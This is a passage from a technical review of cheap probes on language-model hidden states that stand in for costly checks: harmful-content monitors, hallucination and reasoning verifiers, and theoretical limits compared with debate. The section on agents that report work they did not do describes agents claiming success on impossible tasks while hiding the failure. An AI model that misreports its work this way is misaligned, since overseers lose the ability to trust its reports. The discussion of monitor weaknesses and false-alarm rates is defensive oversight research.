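The mean probe was the best probe on complete responses. While responses were still being written, the rolling-average probe caught slightly more harmful ones than the mean probe, with about a fifth of the false alarms. Qwen3Guard caught more harmful responses than any probe and flagged them earlier, but it needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling-average probe.

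Guan and colleagues also show that a probe's threshold can be unreliable. They set each threshold to give false alarms on 5 percent of the safe responses in a calibration set. On the test set of complete responses, the false alarm rate was 19.0 percent for the mean probe, 12.2 percent for the rolling average and 5.6 percent for Qwen3Guard. The mean probe had an AUROC of 0.982, but AUROC does not measure whether a threshold keeps its false alarm rate on new data.

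Changing the pooling rule after training can make a probe perform worse, even though it worked for the moving average. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction fitted to the last token lost up to 0.10 AUROC when the researchers applied it to every token and took the highest score. A likely reason for the difference is that, before the sigmoid, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average hidden state. Training on the average therefore constrains the scores at every position, while training on the last token constrains only that token's score. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues had to penalise large weights a hundred times as strongly for the moving-average probe as for a last-token probe, because single tokens vary much more than averages do.

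Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many alarms on very long inputs, so a pooling method that works for short conversations may need to be replaced for long ones.

### Learning from conversations that turn harmful

In January 2026, a larger Anthropic team (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a probe that reads both the prompt and the reply and produces a new score for every token as the model writes. The probe uses the hidden states from all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers at once. For a model with the dimensions assumed earlier for Gemma, storing those states for one 3,000-token conversation would take more than a gigabyte. The team found it faster to recompute the hidden states during training than to save and reload them.

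The distilled probe mentioned earlier was trained on soft labels from a safety classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on more than about a quarter of the available conversations did not improve it.

Harmful conversations often start out harmless, and training has to account for this. Suppose two conversations open with the same ordinary chemistry question. In conversation A, the user then asks for something dangerous and the model provides it. Conversation B remains a chemistry lesson. For simplicity, let the labels be 1 for A and 0 for B.

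The simplest way to train a probe is to apply the conversation's label to every token. But the hidden states in the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give both conversations the same probability $p$ there. The loss on each token of the opening, added over the two conversations, is

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The probe therefore learns to treat a harmless question as a coin toss. With more conversations, $p$ would approach the share of those with this opening that later turn harmful. That share depends on how many harmful examples the developer put in the training set, and it would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

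Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The first is smoothing. They average the scores before the sigmoid over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w \cdot h_{t-k} + b\right)$$

One odd word then has little effect, as in the last row of the pooling example. In deployment they replace this average with the running average mentioned earlier.

The second change is to weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe considers the text there:

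$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the conversation's label, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A very small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one makes the weights equal. The team used $\tau = 1$.

Suppose the shared opening has 100 positions and each conversation continues for another 20. The probe correctly scores A's ending at 4 and B's ending at −4. It could score the opening at −4, meaning harmless, or at 0, meaning undecided. The table gives the total loss for the two conversations, without the smoothing.

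| Score on the shared opening | Ordinary loss (average over positions) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (harmless) | 3.37 | 0.04 |
| 0 (undecided) | 1.16 | 0.77 |

The ordinary loss is lower when the probe is undecided about a harmless opening, but the weighted loss is much lower when the probe calls the opening harmless. In conversation A, the opening's 100 positions then receive only 0.2 percent of the total weight and the harmful ending receives the rest, so the opening's disagreement with the label barely affects the loss.

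The weighting is deliberately uneven. If the probe gives a high score anywhere in a harmless conversation, that position gets most of the weight and the loss is large. This matches how the probe is used, since one alarm can stop the reply.

McKenzie and colleagues had used a similar softmax to average the scores into a single prediction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses its softmax to average the losses instead, so the probe still makes a separate prediction at each token.

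### Test results and harmless science

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information, none of whom had contributed training data. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations and measured how many of the harmful replies each one missed.

The probe let through fewer than a small dedicated classifier, and almost as few as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the small one. Removing parts of the method made it worse:

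- Without smoothing or weighting, the probe missed the most harmful replies. Either change helped by itself, and the two together worked best.
- A window of about 16 tokens was best. Both much shorter and much longer windows did worse.
- Using every layer gave the lowest miss rate, about 1.4 percent. Each reduction in the number of layers raised it.
- Two other losses, which trained on the highest score so far, did worse than the weighted loss. One difficulty is that only the highest-scoring position then affects the weights, which can make training unstable or slow.

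These comparisons support the training method well, although they all use the same fixed test set. The comparison with the Haiku classifier needs more caution because Cunningham and colleagues mention, without giving a figure, that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the dedicated classifiers did. The thresholds gave all the monitors the same refusal rate on WildChat, but most conversations there have nothing to do with dangerous science. A biologist could therefore get more refusals from the probe even though the average user would notice no difference.

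He et al. trace part of this problem to the weighted loss. The loss on a harmful conversation is low if just one passage scores high, so the probe can rely on a few words that are common in harmful conversations. A harmless discussion of a dangerous virus contains many of the same words.

Their solution is to average the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a single one cannot decide the verdict. During training they also penalise uneven scores within harmless conversations. They tested the changes on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of conversations about biological weapons, and measured AUROC on the logarithmic scale:

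| Monitor | Average score |
|---|---|
| Probe with the *Constitutional Classifiers++* method | 0.654 |
| Probe using the eight highest windows | 0.788 |
| The same probe with the penalty | 0.822 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.824 |

The average combines very different scores on the two test sets. The improved probe scored 0.960 when the harmless conversations came from WildChat, but 0.683 when they were about biology. No earlier probe had scored above 0.535 on the biology set. A developer who tests only against everyday conversation could miss most of the weakness on biology.

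He and colleagues also wrote 448 harmless prompts containing alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections. Every probe did worse on these, and the fine-tuned language model's performance dropped by a comparable amount. Replacing the probe with a larger classifier would therefore not remove the problem, and a distilled probe could inherit some of it from its teacher.

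### What the soft labels add

Training this probe on yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data worked about as well as training it on the classifier's soft labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no numbers for the comparison, so it is unclear whether the result holds for harmless scientific requests.

The comparison also changes both the source and the form of the labels. The soft labels are probabilities from a classifier, while the hard labels are yes-or-no values based on the instructions that produced the text. A third probe, trained on the classifier's verdicts rounded to yes or no, would have separated these effects. If rounding made no difference, the probabilities would be unnecessary, but the classifier's judgement might still be useful.

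Several things could explain why the teacher made little difference. The classifier had presumably learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so its verdicts would mostly duplicate the information in the original labels. It could correct some mislabelled texts, but a probe trained on many thousands of conversations can already average out a moderate number of random errors. Training on more conversations did not improve the probe either, so the labels were probably not what limited it.

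The limit may instead be the probe's linear form. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added terms that multiply hidden-state values, so that the probe can respond to combinations of them. On some models and categories of harmful prompt, this raised accuracy by up to 10 percent over a linear probe. Such a probe might also learn finer distinctions in soft labels that a linear probe cannot represent, but Oldfield and colleagues trained only on yes-or-no labels.

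*Constitutional Classifiers++* also does not report how closely the probe matches its teacher. Bakker and Louizos (2026) measured this for a different classifier, Llama Guard 3, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Six language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters replied to 1,000 prompts from each of two data sets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and Llama Guard labelled every prompt and reply as safe or unsafe. Linear probes trained on 600 of these labels predicted Llama Guard's verdicts on new cases with an average AUROC of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat.

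That is fairly high fidelity from very little data. But each test set had only 200 cases, far too few to measure false-positive rates near 0.1 percent. The study also did not check the verdicts against human judgement, so the figures do not measure the probes' accuracy.

This experiment needed a teacher because the models had just written the replies and nobody had labelled them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), which distilled Llama Guard 3 into small text classifiers, also needed one because its training texts had no labels in the categories the developers wanted. Llama Guard was the best teacher they tried, but its macro-F1 on their benchmark was only 0.517, and it flagged 6.8 percent of harmless texts.

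So a teacher seems most useful for text that a developer collects rather than generates. Anthropic used its classifier's soft labels to replace existing labels on synthetic conversations, where a teacher adds the least. The same classifier could have labelled real, unlabelled scientific conversations, and training the probe on them might have reduced its false alarms on harmless science.

McKenzie and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained probes on synthetic conversations, then added training examples from the more realistic data sets used for testing. GPT-4o labelled these added examples. As few as 32 of them improved the probes significantly. With more, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had been among the best monitors in the study. The probes may have improved partly by learning how GPT-4o in particular labels high stakes, since it had labelled the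 test examples too. But the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o's, so this probably does not explain the whole improvement.

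## Probes that check facts and reasoning

A safety classifier needs only the conversation, but the text of an answer often doesn't show whether a court case exists or a birth date is correct. Fact-checking systems therefore split a long answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and have a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. A sentence can contain tens of claims, and checking each one may take several searches and model calls, so the process is too slow to run while a user waits.

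### Invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a search-based check to label training data for a probe. They checked entities, such as people, dates, places and cited works, instead of whole claims. An entity's label can apply to the exact tokens that make it up, whereas a claim that a pipeline has extracted and reworded no longer lines up with the original text.

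The team asked models for detailed answers about specialist topics, famous people, scholarly references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity in the answers as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The team treated entities with either of the last two labels as invented.

These labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator who checked 50 entities agreed with 84 percent of the labels. When the team planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeller caught 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged entities. If a fifth of all entities were invented, about 44 percent of the "invented" labels would be wrong at those rates.

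The probe is linear, reads one layer near the end of the model, and gives every token a probability. An error often sits in a small part of its entity: in "born in 2002", the final token may be the only wrong one. Training therefore combines two losses:

$$L = (1-\omega)\sum_t c_t\,\ell(y_t, p_t) + \omega \sum_{s} \ell\Big(y_s, \max_{t \in s} p_t\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is a label, $p_t$ is the probe's probability for token $t$, and $s$ is an entity. The weight $c_t$ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The first sum covers every token. The second uses only the highest-scoring token in each entity, which trains the probe to give a high score to at least one token in an invented date and low scores to all tokens in a real one. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which moves the emphasis from the first sum to the second.

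The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike the linear probe, the version with adapters can alter the model's answers.

| Test set | New kind of task? | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | No | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | Yes | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | No | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
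| MATH, worked solutions | Yes | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe beat semantic entropy on all four sets, but it was trained on labels from Claude with web search, not on semantic entropy scores. Claude could look up facts the monitored model lacks, whereas semantic entropy only measures whether the model's answers agree with each other. The same search-based check labelled the long test answers, so the first two rows measure agreement with that check more than accuracy. Semantic entropy had to be adapted to long answers, and it did better on short ones. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it slightly beat the linear probe on MATH, at 0.852 against 0.845.

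A developer can't avoid the expensive labels by training on trivia questions, which are much easier to mark. On long answers, probes trained only on short ones stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long ones, however many examples they had. Probes that flag invented entities also miss errors about how real things relate, such as crediting a real scientist with someone else's real discovery.

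The probe is also far too unreliable to act alone. When Obeso and colleagues let the linear probe wrongly flag 10 percent of the real entities in LongFact, it caught 65 percent of the invented ones. They also used a version with adapters to stop Llama's answers to short factual questions whenever a token scored too high. Meaningfully reducing false answers this way also blocked about half of the correct ones.

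### An error or a hard question

A probe can score well without detecting any errors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the model answers 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones correctly. A probe that recognised hard questions and ignored the answers would have an AUROC of 0.81, even though it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

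*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes several such cues, including the format of the question, and proposes a way to estimate their total effect without finding each one by hand. For example, yes-no questions probably inflated the biomedical results of Kossen and colleagues.

Mixing several kinds of task has a similar effect. The detector in *Grounding Probes* had an AUROC of 0.894 on all tasks together, but an average of 0.859 when each task was scored separately. Models invented more on some tasks than on others, so recognising the task helped the detector. The entity results also pool many answers, and the probe may score somewhat higher because it recognises obscure topics. Comparing real and invented entities within the same answer would remove that advantage.

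### Choosing among several solutions

Mathematics makes it easier to separate errors from difficulty, because a model can attempt the same problem many times and researchers can check each attempt against an answer key. Developers also use repeated attempts to improve accuracy. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions, a verifier scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

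A verifier that reads text has to process all N solutions, and training one takes a lot of data and computation. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one family of mathematics verifiers required 860,000 training examples, and one pipeline for labelling individual steps used an estimated 17 billion tokens from a judge model. General-purpose models can verify solutions without this training, but they tend to accept flawed ones.

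*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) replaces the text-reading verifier with a small network that reads hidden states the model produced while writing. The network takes the last layer's state just before each break between reasoning steps, such as a blank line, with at most 100 states per solution. A linear layer reduces each state to 256 numbers, and two transformer layers relate the steps to one another. The network then averages the results and turns them into a single score. It has 2 to 3.4 million parameters, much larger than a linear probe but far smaller than a language model.

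Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters wrote 64 solutions to each training problem, and a program labeled each solution by comparing its final answer with an answer key. A judge model that could see the key rechecked the answers the program had not accepted, which changed about 3 percent of the labels. HSRM is therefore an alternative to text-reading verifiers rather than a distilled copy of one.

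Training compares the correct solutions $C$ to a problem with the wrong solutions $W$ to the same problem:

$$L = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are scores. Only differences within a problem matter, so lowering every score for a hard problem by the same amount changes nothing. The network gains nothing by recognising hard problems. An ordinary cross-entropy loss does reward this, and when Li and Zhu used it instead, the AUROC within problems fell from 0.718 to 0.687 on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems.

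The tests used new problems from GSM8K and three harder sets. HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-reading verifier with about 55 million parameters, in 15 of 16 comparisons with the four Qwen3 models, and beat it in all six with Llama models. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, HSRM picked a correct solution 81.1 percent of the time and EORM 75.1 percent, while a perfect choice among the eight solutions would have reached 93.0 percent. A verifier with 7 billion parameters did better than HSRM on the harder sets, but it used roughly 100,000 times as much computation per solution. HSRM also beat EORM on olympiad problems after training only on school problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

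HSRM's lead over simpler rules is small. For each model and problem set, Li and Zhu compared HSRM with the best of several rules, such as choosing the shortest solution or the one with the highest total token probability. HSRM's accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below the best rule's to 2.4 points above it. This comparison favours the rules, because a developer would not know in advance which rule would work best. Still, a developer who can test a few rules might get most of the benefit without reading any hidden states.

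HSRM often misranks solutions to the same problem. In one set of experiments, its AUROC within problems was 0.64 to 0.68 on GSM8K and 0.54 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The choice of hidden states mattered more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, reading only the states from the final answer raised this AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that the states from the reasoning can reflect a mistake the model later corrects. The accuracy of the selected solutions rose only from 86.3 to 87.0 percent.

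### Comparing a solution with past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, trained no network at all. For each solution, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the model's reasoning from those at the end, in every layer. They average these differences over 10,000 correct solutions and, separately, over 10,000 wrong ones. A new solution counts as correct if its difference $\Delta$ is closer to the average $V$ of the correct group than to that of the wrong group, where the distance over $L$ layers is

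$$d(\Delta, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta_l - V_l \rVert$$

A program supplied the labels by checking final answers. The reference solutions came from mathematics problems, including the AIME contests up to 2023. The tests used new problems of the same kind, from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions outside mathematics.

On AIME 2024, CLUE correctly classified 80.9 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions, compared with 58.6 percent for a GPT-4o judge. On solutions from Polaris-4B, a stronger model, CLUE scored 81.1 percent and the judge scored 80.1 percent. But 79.2 percent of that model's solutions were right, so accepting all of them would have done nearly as well.

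These figures pool solutions to different problems and do not control for difficulty. Ranking 64 solutions to the same problem is a better test. CLUE's top-ranked solution was more accurate than an average solution in eight of nine combinations of model and test set, by 1.3 to 21.7 percentage points. The exception was Polaris-4B on GPQA, where the top-ranked solution was right 52.5 percent of the time and an average solution 55.2 percent.

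The smallest model gained the most. On AIME 2024, a majority vote among all 64 of its solutions was right on 56.7 percent of problems, while a vote among the 16 that CLUE ranked highest was right on 70.0 percent. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of four problems. Liang and colleagues also found that CLUE worked poorly on models trained mainly to imitate good solutions, and better on models trained by reinforcement learning, which also penalises wrong answers.

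### Signs of failure during reasoning

Earlier probes predicted whether a reasoning model's intermediate answers were correct, which could let the model stop once it had probably found the right one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested how much of such a signal comes from question difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. It attempted logic puzzles, and a program that computed the correct answers supplied the labels. A linear probe read the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer.

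The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on the first set of puzzles, while the model's token probabilities gave only 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof it required, to the baseline.

| Predictor | AUROC, all puzzles together | Correct answer ranked higher, same puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and puzzle facts | 0.681 | 52% |
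| Probe | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across all puzzles, the probe was no better than a baseline that mostly measured difficulty. When comparing two attempts at the same puzzle, the probe did well, while the baseline was close to guessing. The last column covers only 73 pairs, and the probe's 95 percent interval is 64 to 83 percent, but the result is good evidence that the probe detects more than difficulty.

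This result is weaker evidence that the hidden states were needed. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the same 48 tokens ranked 75 percent of the pairs correctly. In most pairs, the wrong attempt went on to state its answer sooner, and the probe ranked only 52 percent of the remaining pairs correctly. It may have learned to recognise which attempt would answer sooner. On GSM8K, Kirin's probe ranked 53 percent of 253 pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

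Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used an expensive check to find out why solutions fail. They restarted each wrong solution from many points and sampled at least four continuations from each. Some problems were too hard for the model, and almost no continuation succeeded even from the beginning. In other cases, continuations could still succeed until one fatal step. The rest were near misses, in which continuations could still reach a right answer up to the end.

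A probe trained on final answers separated Qwen3-8B's right and wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81 on new problems. A classifier using 11 features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.77. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe missed 47 percent of near misses, 81 percent of solutions with a fatal step, and about the same share of solutions to problems the model can't solve. A detector of hard problems should have done best on that last group, so this probe was measuring something else, perhaps how settled the model was on its answer.

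Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes on the success rates of the continuations, so these are distilled probes in the strict sense. One of them scored solutions with a fatal step lower than near misses, while the first probe did the opposite. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the new labels may not fully explain the reversal.

None of this helped find the fatal step. A rule that always picked the same relative position, late in the solution, did better than the distilled probe in every run. Even a probe trained directly on the step's location did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Imprecise labels may be part of the reason, because a handful of continuations gives only a rough success rate. For now, a developer who needs to know where a solution went wrong still has to run the continuations.

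### Agents that report work they did not do

Agents can also make false statements by reporting that they have finished a task when they have not. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect these reports. They gave agents impossible tasks, for example ones where the file reader was broken or the document to download did not exist. Human annotators then read each final report and labelled it unfaithful if it implied success without disclosing the problem. Solvable tasks supplied more examples of faithful reports. The labels therefore came from the task design and the annotators, not from a judge model.

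The linear probe reads hidden states from the agent's first step, a weighted average of up to three recent steps, and the current step, so it can produce a score while the agent is still working. The baselines were two LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were given up to the agent's full record. Unlike the probe, the judges were not trained on this data set. The last column shows what a detector would score if it identified impossible tasks perfectly but used no information from the reports.

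| Agent model | Best judge, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Detector of impossible tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.844 | 0.923 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.838 | 0.934 | 0.80 |

That detector would do almost as well as the judges because all 940 unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, while 1,431 of the 2,270 faithful ones came from solvable tasks. Xu and colleagues give no separate result for impossible tasks, but the probe would need an AUROC of at least roughly 0.75 to 0.83 on them to reach its overall score, even if it perfectly separated unfaithful reports from the reports on solvable tasks. So it seems to distinguish false reports from honest admissions of failure. It could do this partly by recognising the type of impossible task, since the share of false reports ranged from 34 to 72 percent between types.

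Once the hidden states are available, the probe scores a step in about 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 1 to 3 seconds for a judge. The probe's time excludes copying the hidden states from the graphics processor.

A score above 0.5 during the task triggered a prompt telling the agent to review its evidence, and the system applied the same test to the final report. On impossible tasks, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports from 80.9 to 19.7 percent. Instructing the agent to report honestly cut the rate to 33.1 percent on its own, and combining the two methods cut it to 9.8 percent. The experiment included no solvable tasks, where a false alarm might lead an agent to abandon good work.

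The test tasks in the table were new but came from the same families as the training tasks. When Xu and colleagues left all web-research tasks out of training, the Qwen3-8B probe's AUROC on them was 0.498, no better than guessing. Adding at most 36 labelled examples from that family raised the AUROC to 0.842.

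## What the probe loses and why

Xu and colleagues' probe did no better than guessing on a type of task it was not trained on. Most probes lose less performance, and the size of a partial loss depends on how it is measured.

### How much of the check survives

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) distilled ten sampled answers into a confidence figure written after a single answer. The student was the language model itself, Gemma 3 4B, which Cacioli fine-tuned with adapters. The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The number of correct answers set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. Another 1,000 questions were used for testing.

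Cacioli had preregistered the plan and a stopping rule. The plan kept only training questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a high target, and the model learned to write 95 percent almost every time. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.554 to 0.509, which triggered the stopping rule.

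Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, an unplanned step, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with shuffled confidence figures scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each figure to its question. On multiple-choice exam questions, which the training did not include, the AUROC was only 0.616.

Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 57.2 to 49.7 percent. The wrong answers in its training data can't be the whole reason, because the filtered version lost about as much accuracy. A probe on a frozen model avoids this loss because it doesn't change the model's answers.

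The ten-sample score had an AUROC of 0.999, and Cacioli divides 0.774 by this to get 77.5 percent recovered. By that measure, a coin toss would recover half of the check's performance. It makes more sense to subtract a baseline first:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{check}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where each $A$ is an AUROC. The choice of baseline changes the result a lot. The last column applies the same formula to a linear probe that Cacioli fitted to the original model's last layer, which scored 0.805. (The best of six positions scored 0.837.)

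| Baseline | Its AUROC | Recovered by the fine-tuned model | Recovered by the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77% | 81% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 55% | 61% |
| Stated confidence before training | 0.554 | 49% | 56% |
| Entropy of the first answer token | 0.701 | 24% | 35% |

The last row is the most useful for a developer who can read token probabilities, because first-token entropy comes from a single run and needs no training.

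The 0.999 is also a doubtful standard for comparison, because it comes from counting how many of the ten answers were *correct*, which requires an answer key. A deployed check can only count how many answers agree. Phillips and colleagues ran full semantic entropy on Gemma 3 4B and TriviaQA and got 0.752. The fine-tuned model would have recovered 109 percent of that teacher's gain over guessing. The two studies sampled and graded answers differently, so this percentage shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much the share recovered depends on the choice of teacher.

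The fine-tuned model is also of little use when false alarms must be rare, because it gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. Flagging the answers with 5 percent confidence catches about 77 percent of the wrong answers but also flags 22 percent of the right ones. A developer who can tolerate false alarms on only 1 percent of right answers has no usable threshold.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

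Researchers knew about such losses before anyone distilled a safety check. Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that a small network trained to imitate another with the same architecture on handwritten digits made the same prediction as its teacher on over 99 percent of test images. On CIFAR-100, the best student agreed with its teacher, an ensemble of five larger networks, on only 86 percent of test images. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with that ensemble nearly as well.

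Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to optimisation. A student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same weights, but ordinary training failed to find a matching solution. After 5,000 passes through the training data, one such student agreed with its teacher on only 83 percent of the images it was trained on. When the researchers started the student's weights about a third of the way towards the teacher's, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent.

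A linear probe mostly avoids this problem. Its cross-entropy loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If a properly fitted linear probe still disagrees with the check on its own training cases, longer training won't help. Probes that contain small neural networks have some of the same difficulty. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points for the median design, compared with a gap of 3.9 points between their best design and a plain mean probe.

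The student can also be too weak. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* reports that language-model students tend to do worse when their teacher is too much more capable than they are. The gap in capability between a linear probe and a large model is about as large as it can be between a student and a teacher.

### Work that one pass cannot do

Some checks do computation that the monitored model never did, so its hidden states contain no trace of it. Debate is the clearest example. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate's power in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. A polynomial-time judge takes at most some fixed power of the input's length in steps. If two debaters play optimally, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems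 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,498 primes below a million. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Bob plays well, Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

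The judge does little of this work. *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that if a circuit of $s$ simple logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Those bits are enough only because a debater with unlimited computing power has pointed to them.

A probe, by contrast, reads the hidden states from one pass through the model, which has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no further steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass of a transformer, the usual design for language models, stays within a class of problems called TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve these problems, using gates that include majority votes. *Revisiting Padded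 Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that polynomially wider layers do not lift this limit, because they only provide more room for intermediate values.

A linear probe adds only one weighted sum to the forward pass, so the two together stay in the same complexity class as the pass alone. Every problem in that class can be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory, but some problems in PSPACE provably need more. An ideal debate can therefore settle some questions that no such probe can answer correctly on every input.

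The conditions in that argument matter, because practice rarely meets them:

- The debaters play optimally, and the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies only and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, add that an AI system that seems to solve such hard problems has probably learned what typical inputs look like. A real debate therefore computes much less than an ideal one.
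- The input can grow without limit while the network stays the same. The theorem does not rule out success on inputs up to some fixed length.
- The probe must be right on *every* input. A developer usually cares about typical inputs, and these may be much easier.
- The model makes one pass. When it writes out its reasoning, each new token feeds another pass, and the limit no longer applies to the whole process.

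*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. Some tasks have a ceiling close to 100 percent even though no such circuit gets every input right, because the best circuits fail on only a tiny share of inputs. On other tasks, the ceiling is no better than guessing. One such task is to find the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements of five objects, which has 60 possible results. Small transformers that wrote down the result after each step solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers deleted the written steps.

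Nobody knows where debate verdicts on real questions lie between these extremes, so the theory gives no estimate of how much a probe would lose, but it does suggest reading the hidden states late. He and colleagues prove that once a model has finished its written reasoning, a fixed-depth circuit can read the answer from it about as accurately as the model can. On two sets of mathematics problems, deleting the reasoning lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. A probe at the end of the question can't use that reasoning. Even a probe at the end of the reasoning can read only what the model computed for its own answer, which may not include the objections a critic would have raised.

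Semantic entropy is a much easier target. The last hidden state of the question determines the exact probabilities of the first answer token. For one-word answers, the spread of answers that ten samples estimate is therefore fixed before any sampling, although a linear probe can only approximate the formula that computes it from the hidden state. Longer answers require more forward passes, and each token depends on the ones before it.

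An expensive check can also draw on facts that the model lacks. In the work of Obeso and colleagues, for example, the labeller searches the web. A probe trained on those labels can learn to detect that the model is unsure, but it can't recover facts the model never learned, such as the contents of a court record.

### Noisy verdicts

Many checks involve random sampling, so they can give different verdicts on the same case. This puts a cap on measured fidelity. Suppose a check flags a particular case with probability $q$. The chance that two runs of the check agree is

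$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

and the best possible probe, which always gives the more likely verdict, agrees with any one run with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. For $q = 0.8$, two runs agree 68 percent of the time and the probe agrees with a run 80 percent of the time. The probe matches the check better than the check matches itself.

Suppose also that the more likely verdict is always right. A single run of the check is then right 80 percent of the time and the probe is right every time, though its measured fidelity is still 80 percent. Irving and colleagues briefly allow for this when they say that supervised learning can't go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors.

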